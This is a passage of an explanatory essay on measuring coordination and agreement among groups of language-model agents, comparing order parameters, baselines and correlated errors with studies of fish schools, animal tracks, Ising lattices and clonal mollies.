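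order = 1 − unmet constraints / all constraints

If no two agents may edit the same file, a group of four has six constraints, one for each pair. Order is one when every agent has a different file and zero when all four choose the same file. If the agents choose at random among four files, each pair has a one-in-four chance of choosing the same file, so they satisfy 4.5 of the six constraints on average. The baseline is 0.75, so a score of 0.8 is only slightly better than chance.

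This measure doesn't show how the group met its constraints. One capable agent might have assigned all the files, or a program might have done so before the agents started. The measure also depends on how the list is written, since splitting one requirement into three triples its weight.

### Convergence in discussions and on Moltbook

Different text measures can lead to different conclusions about the same discussion. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five language models had to agree on a short label for the theme of an online comment. The models took turns in a fixed order for one to five rounds, and each received one-sentence summaries of the earlier turns.

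The overlap in wording between the models' labels generally increased with more rounds. The average cosine between embeddings also rose, but it dropped in the final round, leaving only a marginal increase overall. Intrinsic dimension changed much more. It estimates how many independent directions a cloud of points varies in, based on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. It fell sharply in groups of three and five models, mostly during the first exchange, and remained fairly stable in pairs.

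Parfenova and colleagues interpret the fall in intrinsic dimension as a compression of meaning that barely shows up in cosine similarity. However, they calculated intrinsic dimension from all the labels in a round, pooled across many comments. It could therefore fall because labels for different comments became more alike, even if the models agreed no better about any single comment. Every simulation also included some discussion, so the results do not separate the effect of models reading each other's labels from the effect of simply revising their own.

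The instructions affected wording more than extra discussion did. When the prompt gave a formal definition of a label, the average overlap score for five models rose from 0.62 after one round to 0.71 after five. When the prompt asked them to summarize the comment from a social scientist's perspective, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Someone comparing two groups without noticing that their prompts differed could easily mistake the gap in scores for a difference in how well the groups coordinate.

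Moltbook provides a much larger sample. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, averaged the embeddings of all posts from each day and compared the averages of different days. After the first burst of activity, the cosines between daily averages were close to one, even though individual posts from those days had low cosines with one another. Using only the daily averages would have wrongly suggested that the society had converged on one subject.

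The same algebra as before explains much of this. If N posts a day have an average cosine c with each other and with posts from other days, the cosine between two daily averages is about

c / (1/N + (1 − 1/N) × c)

With c = 0.1, this is 0.69 for 20 posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook grew to tens of thousands of posts a day, and we would expect near-identical averages from any set of posts that large if its mix of topics stayed the same. Growth in the number of posts may also have caused part of the early rise.

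Li and colleagues used other measures that are less open to this problem. They calculated how similar each post was to its ten nearest neighbours on the same day, and found that this similarity rose for about three days and then stayed level. They also split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an early and a late half. Between the two halves, agents were as likely to move away from the average of all posts as towards it.

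To look for a more direct effect, they compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. On average, its later posts were no closer than its earlier ones to the post it had commented on. The change was about the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day, used as a baseline for topics everyone was discussing. This is fairly good evidence against lasting convergence in what agents posted, but it does not rule out short-lived effects within a conversation.

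### Agents on a grid

Researchers can avoid having to find a substitute for headings by giving agents positions. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* with SwarmBench, a set of five tasks on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it. In each round, it can move one square, stay where it is or take an action specific to the task. It can also send nearby agents an anonymous message of up to 120 characters.

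The agents' moves are vectors in a common frame, so Ruan and colleagues could calculate polarization almost as researchers do for fish. They counted an agent that stays still as a vector of length zero, so their measure falls when agents stop, even if the rest all move in the same direction, whereas the animal formula discards speed. They also calculated the entropy of the moves, the share of the most common action and the average cosine similarity between messages. They used only unique messages for the cosine similarity, which removes the clearest cases of agreement, where several agents send identical text.

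Whether high polarization helps depends on the task. At least five agents have to push in the same direction to move a heavy obstacle. Agents catch a fleeing prey by occupying the squares on all four sides of it (walls also count), so they may need to arrive from different directions. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes drifted towards the bottom right of the grid wherever their target was. A shared habit like this would produce high polarization without any coordination, much as a current does when it carries fish in the same direction.

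Ruan and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. No model did best on every task, and 11 of the 13 scored zero at moving the obstacle. Ruan and colleagues conclude that, across tasks, success was more closely related to physical measures, such as how far agents moved or how often they pushed together, than to the content of messages. But results varied by task. When agents chased prey, the score correlated most strongly with the proportion of digits in their messages, which may indicate that they were sharing coordinates. When they had to switch a light on and off in unison, it correlated most strongly with message length.

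Messages appeared to affect what agents did next. When Ruan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an agent's next action, the messages the agent had just received were often better predictors than what it could see. But an agent can respond to its neighbours in every round while the group makes no progress.

In the task that Ruan and colleagues call flocking, agents had to form a target shape, such as a hollow square. They scored each group by the reduction in its total distance from that shape since the start, rather than by polarization. This is a joint-task measure with a built-in baseline, because each group is compared with its own random starting arrangement.

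### Testing an order parameter

A measure of a group's order should not change when the options are renamed. If a researcher numbers three hotels 1, 2 and 3 and averages the choices, a group split evenly between hotels 1 and 3 has the same average as one that unanimously chose hotel 2. Entropy avoids this problem because it uses only the share of agents choosing each option. The researcher should also run the agents again with the labels swapped. If 90% choose option A whichever answer it stands for, they are agreeing on the letter rather than the answer. With the two answers scored +1 and −1, the average vote across both versions is then zero. Swapping the labels serves the same purpose as checking whether fish mill equally often in both directions. It does not remove a preference for an answer's content, because that preference follows the answer to its new label.

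For text, researchers should measure the baseline with texts that the agents could plausibly have written without coordinating. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts had a median cosine of only about 0.11, since they shared neither topic nor format. For a stricter comparison, they used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72. If ten agents answered one question with ten different ideas and an average cosine of 0.7 between answers, their average embedding would have a length of about 0.85. *Artificial Hivemind* treated cosines above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas also exceeded that threshold. The paper's own same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often,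 so some similarity remains unexplained.

Human answers provide another baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.657 between people's answers to a set of prompts, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.857 between repeated answers from the same model. The models' answers were more alike than people's, but most of their similarity was also present in the human answers.

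Group size can change an order parameter even when behaviour stays the same. Zampetaki, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish*, tracked zebrafish in three dimensions and used the same cut-offs as for the golden shiners. Two fish never formed a swarm and three seldom did, but swarming was the dominant state in groups of 50. Part of this trend would appear even if the fish had random headings. In three dimensions, three random headings have an average polarization of about 0.54, well above the limit of 0.35 for a swarm, while 50 have about 0.13. Zampetaki and colleagues also grouped individual fish in the large group with their two nearest neighbours, and these trios behaved much like isolated groups of three. Researchers can similarly compare agent groups of different sizes by drawing subgroups of equal size from them, or by using the average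 over pairs.

Finally, a result about text should hold up with a second embedding model, provided that the researcher measures a new baseline for it. According to *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026), sentence embeddings from the BERT family of models give unrelated texts a cosine of 0.4 to 0.7. The average of ten such embeddings would therefore have a length of 0.68 to 0.85, even though the texts are unrelated. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models and found that nine were crowded, meaning that their embeddings were concentrated in a few dominant directions. For those nine, measures that compare the rank order of the numbers in two embeddings matched human judgements of similarity and related labels better than cosine did. For the other ten, the choice of measure made almost no difference. The way a model was trained doesn't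 reliably show whether it is crowded, because one of the nine had been trained specifically for comparison by cosine. Parupudi suggests measuring the share of total variance in the most variable dimension, and classes a model as crowded if that share is above 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues got consistent results with a second embedding model, whereas the Moltbook study used only one.

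## Agreement without interaction among copies of one model

Copies of one language model can score high on an order parameter without interacting, because they have a shared prior, meaning that they tend to give similar answers before any of them hears from another. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of people and agents that had to converge on common expressions. Before anyone had interacted, the agents' expressions were already far more alike than the people's, whatever the proportion of agents in the group. Data from the final round alone would not show how much of the agents' agreement had been there from the start.

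Biologists have a related problem, because animals that ignore each other may still move alike if the same thing attracts them.

### Animals at the same waterhole

In dry country, mammals regularly come to waterholes to drink. If a researcher analyses their tracks without knowing where the water is, the animals may appear to be seeking each other's company. Fronville, Blaum and colleagues (2025) give this example of a shared cause in *Considering landscape heterogeneity improves the inference of inter-individual interactions from movement data*, and use simulations to test how badly such causes mislead standard methods.

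The study simulated pairs of animals in five scenarios. In the first, two animals moved side by side towards better habitat. In the second, they approached the same rich area from opposite sides. The third had scattered patches of good habitat, and the fourth had barriers that neither animal could cross. In all four, the animals ignored each other. In the fifth, they ignored the landscape and moved towards each other.

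Fronville and colleagues then applied three methods. The dynamic interaction index measures how similar two animals' simultaneous steps are in direction and length. The other two methods are versions of step selection analysis, which compares each step an animal took with 20 random steps it could have taken from the same place. One version tests whether the real steps brought the animal closer to its companion than the random ones would have. The other tests whether the real steps led into areas the companion tends to use.

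All three methods detected the real attraction in the fifth scenario, but they also detected attraction that did not exist. The index did so when the animals moved side by side. The distance version of step selection did so in both scenarios where habitat improved steadily. Both versions of step selection produced false detections in patchy habitat, and more of them as barriers took up more of the landscape and confined the animals to the same places.

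Adding habitat quality to the step selection analysis removed most of the false detections, but it did not help with animals that approached from opposite sides. With every step these animals took, habitat quality rose and the distance to the companion fell. The correlation between the two was −0.97, so no statistical method could separate their effects. For cases without habitat data, Fronville and colleagues recommend a correction that removes whatever location alone can predict about the companion's distance or use of the area. This correction eliminated most of the false interactions and preserved the real one.

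Another approach keeps each animal's movements and changes only their timing relative to other animals' movements. Path shuffling puts the days of each track in random order. Two animals that visit the same waterhole on unrelated days will still meet there about as often as before, but two that travel together will meet much less. However, a shuffled track may end one day in one place and start the next day somewhere else. Gahm, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *A wrap-around movement path randomization method to distinguish social and spatial drivers*, compared path shuffling with a method that avoids most of these jumps. This method shifts each whole track by a random number of days and moves whatever runs past the end of the study back to the beginning.

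They tested both methods on 30 simulated animals that moved for 50 days. When the animals had fixed home ranges and ignored each other, neither method detected any attraction. When the home ranges drifted steadily away from where they began, both methods wrongly detected attraction, and path shuffling did so more often. The animals had all started in one area, so a large time shift compared one animal's early days with another's late ones, when they could be far apart. The altered tracks then contained too few chance meetings, which made the real number of meetings look high. Only the smallest shifts avoided this error.

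Gahm and colleagues also applied the methods to 75 griffon vultures with GPS tags in the Negev Desert. They counted two vultures as interacting if the birds flew within a kilometre of each other at two successive fixes, ten minutes apart. Every vulture had more partners and more interactions than in the altered data, even when no track was shifted by more than a day. Gahm and colleagues conclude that the vultures were attracted to each other. Fixed features of the landscape cannot explain the result, but short-lived ones might. A carcass that lasts one day could attract two vultures that pay no attention to each other, and shifting one of their tracks by a day would remove that meeting too.

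A shared prompt affects AI agents in the way that a shared landscape affects animals. Copies of a model that receive the same question converge on an answer much as animals converge on water, so an analysis that ignores the question may attribute their agreement to interaction.

### Ten copies that never communicate

Suppose an operator asks ten copies of a model the same yes/no question. The copies never communicate, and each answers yes with probability 0.95. With yes scored as +1 and no as −1, the average vote is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which makes the group almost as ordered by this measure as a flock of starlings. All ten answer yes in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of runs.

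Over many runs, the correlation between two agents is correctly zero here, because each departs from its usual answer independently of the other. It would be positive if one agent were more likely to depart from its usual answer when the other did. Their mutual information, the number of bits by which one agent's answer reduces uncertainty about the other's, is also zero.

Suppose half of the runs use a different question, to which each copy answers yes with probability 0.05. Across all the runs, each agent then answers yes half the time. Two agents give the same answer in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of runs, compared with 50% for two fair coins. Because yes and no are equally common, the correlation between the two agents' answers is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, which is 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81. The mutual information is about 0.55 bits, out of a maximum of one.

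A correlation also reduces the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If N answers have an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. The effective sample size is therefore

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For the ten copies this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.81), or 1.2.

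| Measure | One question, 95% yes | Equal mix of 95% and 5% questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order (size of the average vote) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Runs in which all ten agree | 60% | 60% |
| Correlation between two agents | 0 | 0.81 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Effective sample size | 10 | 1.2 |

Agreement among copies of one model is unreliable evidence of interaction because the copies share a constant prior. When prompts vary, covariance between their answers is unreliable evidence too. Researchers can easily mix prompts by accident, because agents working through a list of tasks receive a new prompt every few minutes, and a record of their answers over time therefore combines responses to different prompts.

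The drop from 10 to 1.2 also shows that effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. Ten runs provide ten independent observations of how often this model answers yes to the first question, but they provide little more evidence than one run about whether yes is correct, because any error in the model's usual answer affects all ten copies.

### Bias and coupling on a lattice

Once agents can read each other's answers, researchers have to separate the effect of a shared preference from the effect of contact. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separated the two using copies of one model on a square grid. Each copy had a state, yes or no. Opposite edges of the grid were joined, so every copy had four neighbours. A program repeatedly picked a copy at random, told it its neighbours' states and asked, "What state would you like to have?" The reply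 became its new state. De Nobili repeated this on grids from 10 by 10 upwards, at many sampling temperatures and with three small open-weight models, which took about a billion model calls.

To check for a preference for one label, De Nobili swapped yes and no in half of the runs, both when describing the neighbours and when recording the reply. If a model prefers one label, the swap should reverse the sign of its average state. Near the temperatures at which they fluctuated most, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini showed this reversal, with averages of about ±0.8 and ±0.65. Mistral 7B had averages of about 1.0 and −0.5. De Nobili attributes the difference to Mistral's strong bias. But a preference for one word, however strong, should produce averages of equal size and opposite sign, so something else probably differed between the two versions.

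Swapping the labels reveals a preference but does not measure how strongly neighbours influence each other. For that, De Nobili used the log of every update. Let k be the sum of the four neighbours' states, which runs from −4 (all no) to +4 (all yes), and let p be the probability that the agent then chooses yes. The fitted model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2(h + Jk)

The bias h determines what an agent does when its neighbours are evenly split, and the coupling J determines how much each neighbour shifts that choice. A researcher can estimate both from the log alone by counting how often agents chose yes for each value of k.

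At the lowest temperature, Llama had a bias of about 2.8 and a coupling of about 0.35. With evenly split neighbours, the log-odds of yes are 2 × 2.8 = 5.6, which corresponds to a 99.6% chance of yes. If all four neighbours say no, the log-odds fall to 2 × (2.8 − 4 × 0.35) = 2.8, and the agent still has a 94% chance of choosing yes. A grid of such agents will be almost unanimous, and preventing them from seeing each other would reduce their agreement only slightly.

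Llama had the strongest coupling of the three models. Phi-4-mini's coupling was close to zero at every temperature. Its bias fell from about 2.7 to almost zero by a temperature of 0.3. Mistral's coupling was between 0.1 and 0.2, with large uncertainty, and its bias remained substantial at all temperatures.

De Nobili compares Llama's bias of 2.8 with its coupling of 0.35 per neighbour and concludes that bias outweighs coupling by nearly a factor of ten. This overstates the gap, because four neighbours that agree have a combined effect of 1.4, which is half the bias. The fit also depends on rare cases. When nearly every agent prefers yes, few agents have four neighbours that say no, so there is little evidence of how they would respond. For Mistral, De Nobili had to combine data from neighbouring temperatures to get a stable estimate.

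The experiment also shows how a measure borrowed from physics can mislead. In the Ising model of a magnet, each site on a grid points up or down and tends to match its neighbours. Near a critical temperature, large aligned regions form and the average state fluctuates strongly. Susceptibility measures these fluctuations, and its peak grows as L^1.75, where L is the side length of the grid. Physicists use such exponents to identify how a system orders, because very different systems have the same exponent if they order in the same way.

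De Nobili found exponents of 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral. The Phi-4-mini exponent matches the Ising value, but its agents hardly responded to their neighbours, and without coupling they could not have formed large aligned regions. De Nobili therefore calls the match a coincidence and attributes it to how abruptly the bias disappears as the temperature rises.

That explanation seems incomplete. If agents are independent and have the same bias, their fluctuations average out, and susceptibility should not grow with the size of the grid. Some of the growth may come from pooling the normal and swapped runs. Mistral's averages of 1.0 and −0.5 differ in magnitude, and the susceptibility formula counts this difference as a fluctuation. On a 35-by-35 grid at a temperature of about 1.1, the difference would produce a susceptibility of about 70 even if nothing fluctuated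 within a run, compared with the 80 or so that De Nobili reports. This contribution would grow as L². Mixing two conditions may therefore have created apparent collective behaviour, as mixing two questions did for the ten copies.

The estimates of bias and coupling depend on the prompt but not on the exponents. The prompt gave the agents no reason to match their neighbours. When a scoring rule favoured the majority, Wang's agents chose the majority option every time. De Nobili reports that changing the prompt could dramatically alter the balance between bias and coupling, so the results describe three models under one prompt.

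De Nobili also argues that agreement among copies is informative only if coupling is at least as strong as bias. Strong coupling would show that the agents had influenced each other, but influence doesn't make their agreement better evidence that an answer is right. If nine agents copy a tenth, their coupling is very strong, but their ten answers provide only as much evidence as one. Agreement is more informative when the agents reached the answer independently or contributed different information.

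### How many independent answers a group contains

Many systems ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This works well if errors are independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns competition mathematics, points out that one model with one prompt repeats its systematic mistakes regardless of the random seed. At an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. The paper reports that giving the attempts different strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, did not solve the problem.

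The gains from extra answers shrink because averaging removes only some of the error. If each answer has variance σ², the variance of the average of N answers is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging more answers reduces the error from random differences between them, but not the error they share. The effective sample size therefore approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two answers.

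A majority vote has the same limitation. Suppose that a model is right on 95% of attempts for 70% of questions, and on only 5% of attempts for the other 30%. A single attempt is then right 68% of the time. A majority of nine independent voters with that accuracy would be right on about 87% of questions. A majority of nine copies of the model is right on only 70%, because it is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second.

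Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the correlation directly. They asked seven open-weight models whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times at a temperature of 0.7, under three versions of the prompt. They calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect proposed answers, so the models' ability to tell the two apart could not inflate it.

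On a balanced set of items, correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, doubling the judgements from ten to twenty would raise the effective number of independent judgements only from 1.116 to 1.123. The correlation did not appear to depend on model size. In the statistical model that Zhang and Martinez propose, repeated judgements of one item are independent, but each item has its own probability of acceptance. The mixed questions above have the same structure, with two probabilities instead of a range.

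Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether nine models from seven developers could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. In about half of the mistakes on those items, a model reported a contradiction where the majority saw none.

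Kohli also tested whether the errors were correlated because the same items were hard for every model. Shuffling each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement preserved its error rate but reduced the average correlation to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the correlation. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%.

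In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and found that stronger models' errors were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.42 for three Gemini models from one company. Adding five weaker open-weight models to these six raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

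| Group | Answers per item | Average correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 | Zhang and Martinez |
| Nine models, seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
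| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |

The rows come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. A higher effective number does not guarantee better decisions. The majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven, because the weaker models made the votes more independent but also added errors.

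Ignoring the correlation can lead to wrong conclusions. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the ten open-weight judges significantly preferred one kind of response. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant preference in 79% of draws, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

These models exchanged no messages. A team of models from several companies may therefore also agree a lot before its members communicate, so mixing models does not remove the need to measure how much they agree without contact.

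### Baselines without interaction

Running the agents alone is the most direct way to measure how much they agree without interaction. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) included this baseline in an experiment with simple learning programs, not language models. The programs all used the same fixed image encoder, and each learned invented words such as "slithy" and "vorpal" from its own set of example pictures. They were unanimous on 97.8% of choices with feedback from the group and 93.3% without it. The shared encoder was enough to produce nearly all of the agreement. This left little room for feedback to make a difference, and Vera suggests repeating the test with word meanings on which the programs agree less at first.

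Experiments with language models should give isolated agents as many turns as interacting ones, and have them use those turns to reread and revise their earlier answers. Copies that reconsider alone may all change their answers in the same direction, and researchers who compared interacting agents with agents that answered only once would mistake that change for an effect of discussion.

Researchers can also disrupt the shared prior and test whether the group still reaches agreement, as Bin Tareaf (2026) did with a naming game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. A program repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and proposed one of ten names. The group had a convention once the paired agents had proposed the same name in at least 95% of the last 50 interactions. Conventions formed so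 readily that the agents hardly seemed to negotiate.

However, all the agents had seen the names in the same order, so a shared preference for a position in the list would lead them to the same name. The program had also counted any unreadable reply as a vote for the first name. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the list in its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Seven of the eight models tested still formed conventions, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer formed them reliably. The agents could therefore coordinate through interaction, but the original set-up had made it easier for them to agree. Shuffling the list removes the effect of preferences for a position, but not of preferences for a particular name.

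A statistical model that leaves out interaction is useful when researchers can't rerun the agents. They estimate each agent's tendencies, predict its behaviour from those alone, and check how much the prediction improves when the model includes other agents' messages. El and colleagues fitted such a model to their discussions, using only each agent's assigned persona and the question. It predicted the next opinion no better than chance for three of their four language models, and with about 60% accuracy for the fourth. A statistical model that included the opinions of connected agents, and whether the prompt had described them as friendly or unfriendly, reached 75% to 86% accuracy.

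This is good evidence that those agents influenced each other, and it contrasts with De Nobili's results. These agents had different personas and exchanged reasons, whereas De Nobili's had identical prompts and saw only their neighbours' states. The scoring also matters, because El and colleagues gave changes of opinion as much weight as unchanged opinions, although changes were rarer. A model that gives every agent a fixed leaning cannot predict when an agent will change its mind, so it will score badly even if those leanings explain most of the agreement in the group.

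Shuffling partners between runs is the closest equivalent of shifting the vultures' tracks. Suppose an operator runs the same discussion 100 times. A researcher can compare the planner from one run with the verifier from another, at the same round. Like a pair from a single run, these two agents have the same weights and question and have taken the same number of turns, but neither has read the other's messages. If planners and verifiers are more alike within runs than across runs, something that happened during the run made them more alike. Contact between the agents is the most likely explanation, although a search result that both read would have the same effect.

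The shuffled partners must have received the same question. In the mixed example, two copies from different runs of the same question agree 90.5% of the time, exactly as often as two copies from one run, so the comparison correctly shows no interaction. Two copies from randomly chosen runs agree only 50% of the time. Using that figure as the baseline would make the effect of the questions look like very strong influence between copies, much as too large a shift made drifting animals look sociable.

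Comparing agents within one prompt avoids this error, but it may leave little variation to study. If each copy answers yes 95% of the time, two independent copies will both answer no in only one run in 400, so estimating a correlation reliably takes thousands of runs. If they always answer yes, the correlation is undefined, and researchers cannot tell from the data whether the copies agree because of a shared prior or because of influence. It is better to use a question on which isolated copies are evenly divided. Ten such copies would be unanimous by chance in only about 0.2% of runs. If they were unanimous in half of the runs after a discussion, contact would be the best explanation, provided that copies revising their answers alone for the same number of rounds remained divided.

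## Randomness and individual differences in groups of identical agents

Physicists who model flocks usually assume that every member follows the same rule and makes its own random errors. Copies of a language model fit the assumption of a common rule better than animals do, since even sibling animals differ in size and temperament. The copies fit the assumption of independent errors less well, because ten of them may vary independently, vary together or hardly vary at all, depending on what they read, how a program samples their outputs and what the task is.

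### Noise in models of flocks

In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), Vicsek and colleagues simulated particles that all move at the same constant speed. At each step, a particle takes on the average heading of all particles within a fixed radius, including itself, plus a random error that it draws separately from the others:

new heading = average heading nearby + random error

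When the errors are large, polarization is near zero. As Vicsek and colleagues reduced the errors at a fixed density, polarization rose towards one.

In a simpler version of the model, every particle sees the whole flock, and its error is equally likely to take any value between −a and +a (in radians). Errors then limit the polarization of a large flock to sin(a)/a, which is 0.95 for errors of up to 30 degrees either way, 0.64 for up to 90 degrees, and zero for up to 180 degrees. In the full model, particles see only their surroundings, so different parts of the flock can drift apart and order breaks down at a lower noise level.

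This calculation works only if the particles' errors are independent. If the same random error turned every particle, polarization would stay at one no matter how large the error was, and the whole flock would zigzag together.

The effect of noise also depends on where it enters the model. In the original model, physicists thought that order disappeared gradually as noise increased. According to *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment* (Yan, 2024), order disappears abruptly if particles make errors in perceiving their neighbours instead of in setting their own heading. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* likewise found that the type of transition depends on how noise enters the model. Both kinds of noise have counterparts in language-model agents. Sampling adds randomness to what an agent writes,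 and differences between contexts change what it reads.

Noise can reorganise a group as well as disrupt it. In *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish*, Chan and Kanso (2026) found that noise drives a model school's switch from milling to swimming in one direction. Noise in real fish is also more complicated than in the models. In *Inherent noise appears as a Lévy walk in fish schools*, Murakami, Niizato and colleagues (2015) tracked ayu, a Japanese river fish, and found that individuals wandered from the centre of their school faster than they would in an ordinary random walk. Assuming independent errors is therefore a simplification for animals too, though often a useful one.

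### Clonal fish that behave differently

The closest animal equivalent of a group of identical agents may be a brood of Amazon mollies, small freshwater fish that are all female. They mate with males of related species, but the sperm only triggers development, and the young are genetic clones of their mother. The young need no parental care, so researchers can separate them at birth.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested whether clonal fish would behave alike if they grew up alike. The mothers were sisters from one brood. The researchers took twelve young from each new brood and assigned four to each of three treatments. In one treatment, the four fish lived apart from birth, each in a quarter of a small tank. Sponge dividers let water through but kept the fish from seeing or touching each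 other. In the other two treatments, the four fish lived together for 7 or 28 days before the dividers went in. At seven weeks old, each fish swam alone in a shallow round tank for five minutes while software measured how far it travelled. Each fish took the test four times, once every other day.

Repeated tests make it possible to separate lasting differences between fish from variation in one fish's behaviour:

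repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Repeatability was about 30% even among fish that had lived apart since birth. Growing up with siblings did not detectably change it, and the clones varied about as much as fish of a related non-clonal species. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that tiny differences in food, temperature or chemical cues may have grown through feedback, that the fish may have differed in how their genes were regulated, or that chance events during development may have had lasting effects.

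Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 isolated clonal fish every three seconds during the day for ten weeks to find out when the differences begin (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*). Swimming speed already had a repeatability of 0.65 on the first day of life, and the differences widened as the fish grew.

The most recent study, *Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a shared danger would make clones more alike. The researchers tracked 107 clones from 13 mothers for their first four weeks. About half lived in water that flowed from a tank with a predatory cichlid. Twice a week the researchers fed the cichlid a small molly, which added an injured fish's chemical alarm signals to the water. The exposed clones swam a little more slowly on average and spent more time near a refuge. But the share of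 variation due to lasting individual differences rose by about the same amount in both groups over the month.

The two behaviours seem to have had different origins. A fish's mother accounted for 66% of the variance in speed but only 2% of the variance in refuge use. Differences between fish with the same mother accounted for 6% of the variance in speed and 27% in refuge use. A mother's own speed did not predict her offspring's speed. The 66% figure is very uncertain (the plausible range is 37% to 89%) because there were only 13 mothers. The 2022 study, which had eight mothers, found no effect of the mother.

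Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth. The effect of mothers on speed supports this, but refuge use is harder to interpret because its repeatability started low and grew over the following weeks. A difference that persists under one kind of stress could still have developed after birth.

### Where copies can differ

A copy of a language model has no developmental history to set it apart from other copies. If two copies have the same context, their answers can differ only because of sampling or small rounding effects in the hardware. That difference doesn't carry over to the next call unless something records it.

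Researchers could also measure repeatability in agents, by asking each one the same yes/no question many times. If ten copies with the same context each say yes half of the time, all the variance is within individuals and repeatability is zero. Their memory files might instead differ, so that five agents say yes 80% of the time and five say yes 20% of the time. With yes scored as 1 and no as 0, the variance between agents is then 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so repeatability is 36%, slightly more than in the fish. An operator could swap two agents' dispositions by swapping their memory files, which is not possible with the fish.

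A chance event can also have lasting effects if an agent's output becomes part of its later context. An agent that happens to guess high in one round and reads that guess in the next may keep guessing high. This resembles the feedback that Bierbach and colleagues suggest for mollies. If an agent has no memory, a chance event can have a lasting effect on it only by changing its surroundings.

### A temperature in words and a die

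Wang used agents without memory, messages or names, so that any variation had to come from what they saw around them or from randomness. One experiment tested whether a model would behave randomly if the prompt told it how random to be. It used the Ising model, in which the magnet's temperature sets the noise level. If h is the sum of the four neighbours' states, each +1 or −1, then a site at temperature T takes the state +1 with probability

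p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2h/T))

If three neighbours are at +1 and one is at −1, then h = 2. At T = 4, p is about 73%, so out of 1,000 sites in this situation, about 730 should take the value +1.

Wang told four models that they were such a site, gave them a temperature and repeated each query 32 times. All four (Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) returned the more probable state at every temperature. A thousand of these agents would therefore all choose +1. DeepSeek and Qwen had calculated the correct probability in their reasoning. One reply read, "I have no random number generator here". When a tool supplied a random number, the agents compared it with p and their choices matched the formula. However, the noise then came from the tool and followed a rule Wang had set.

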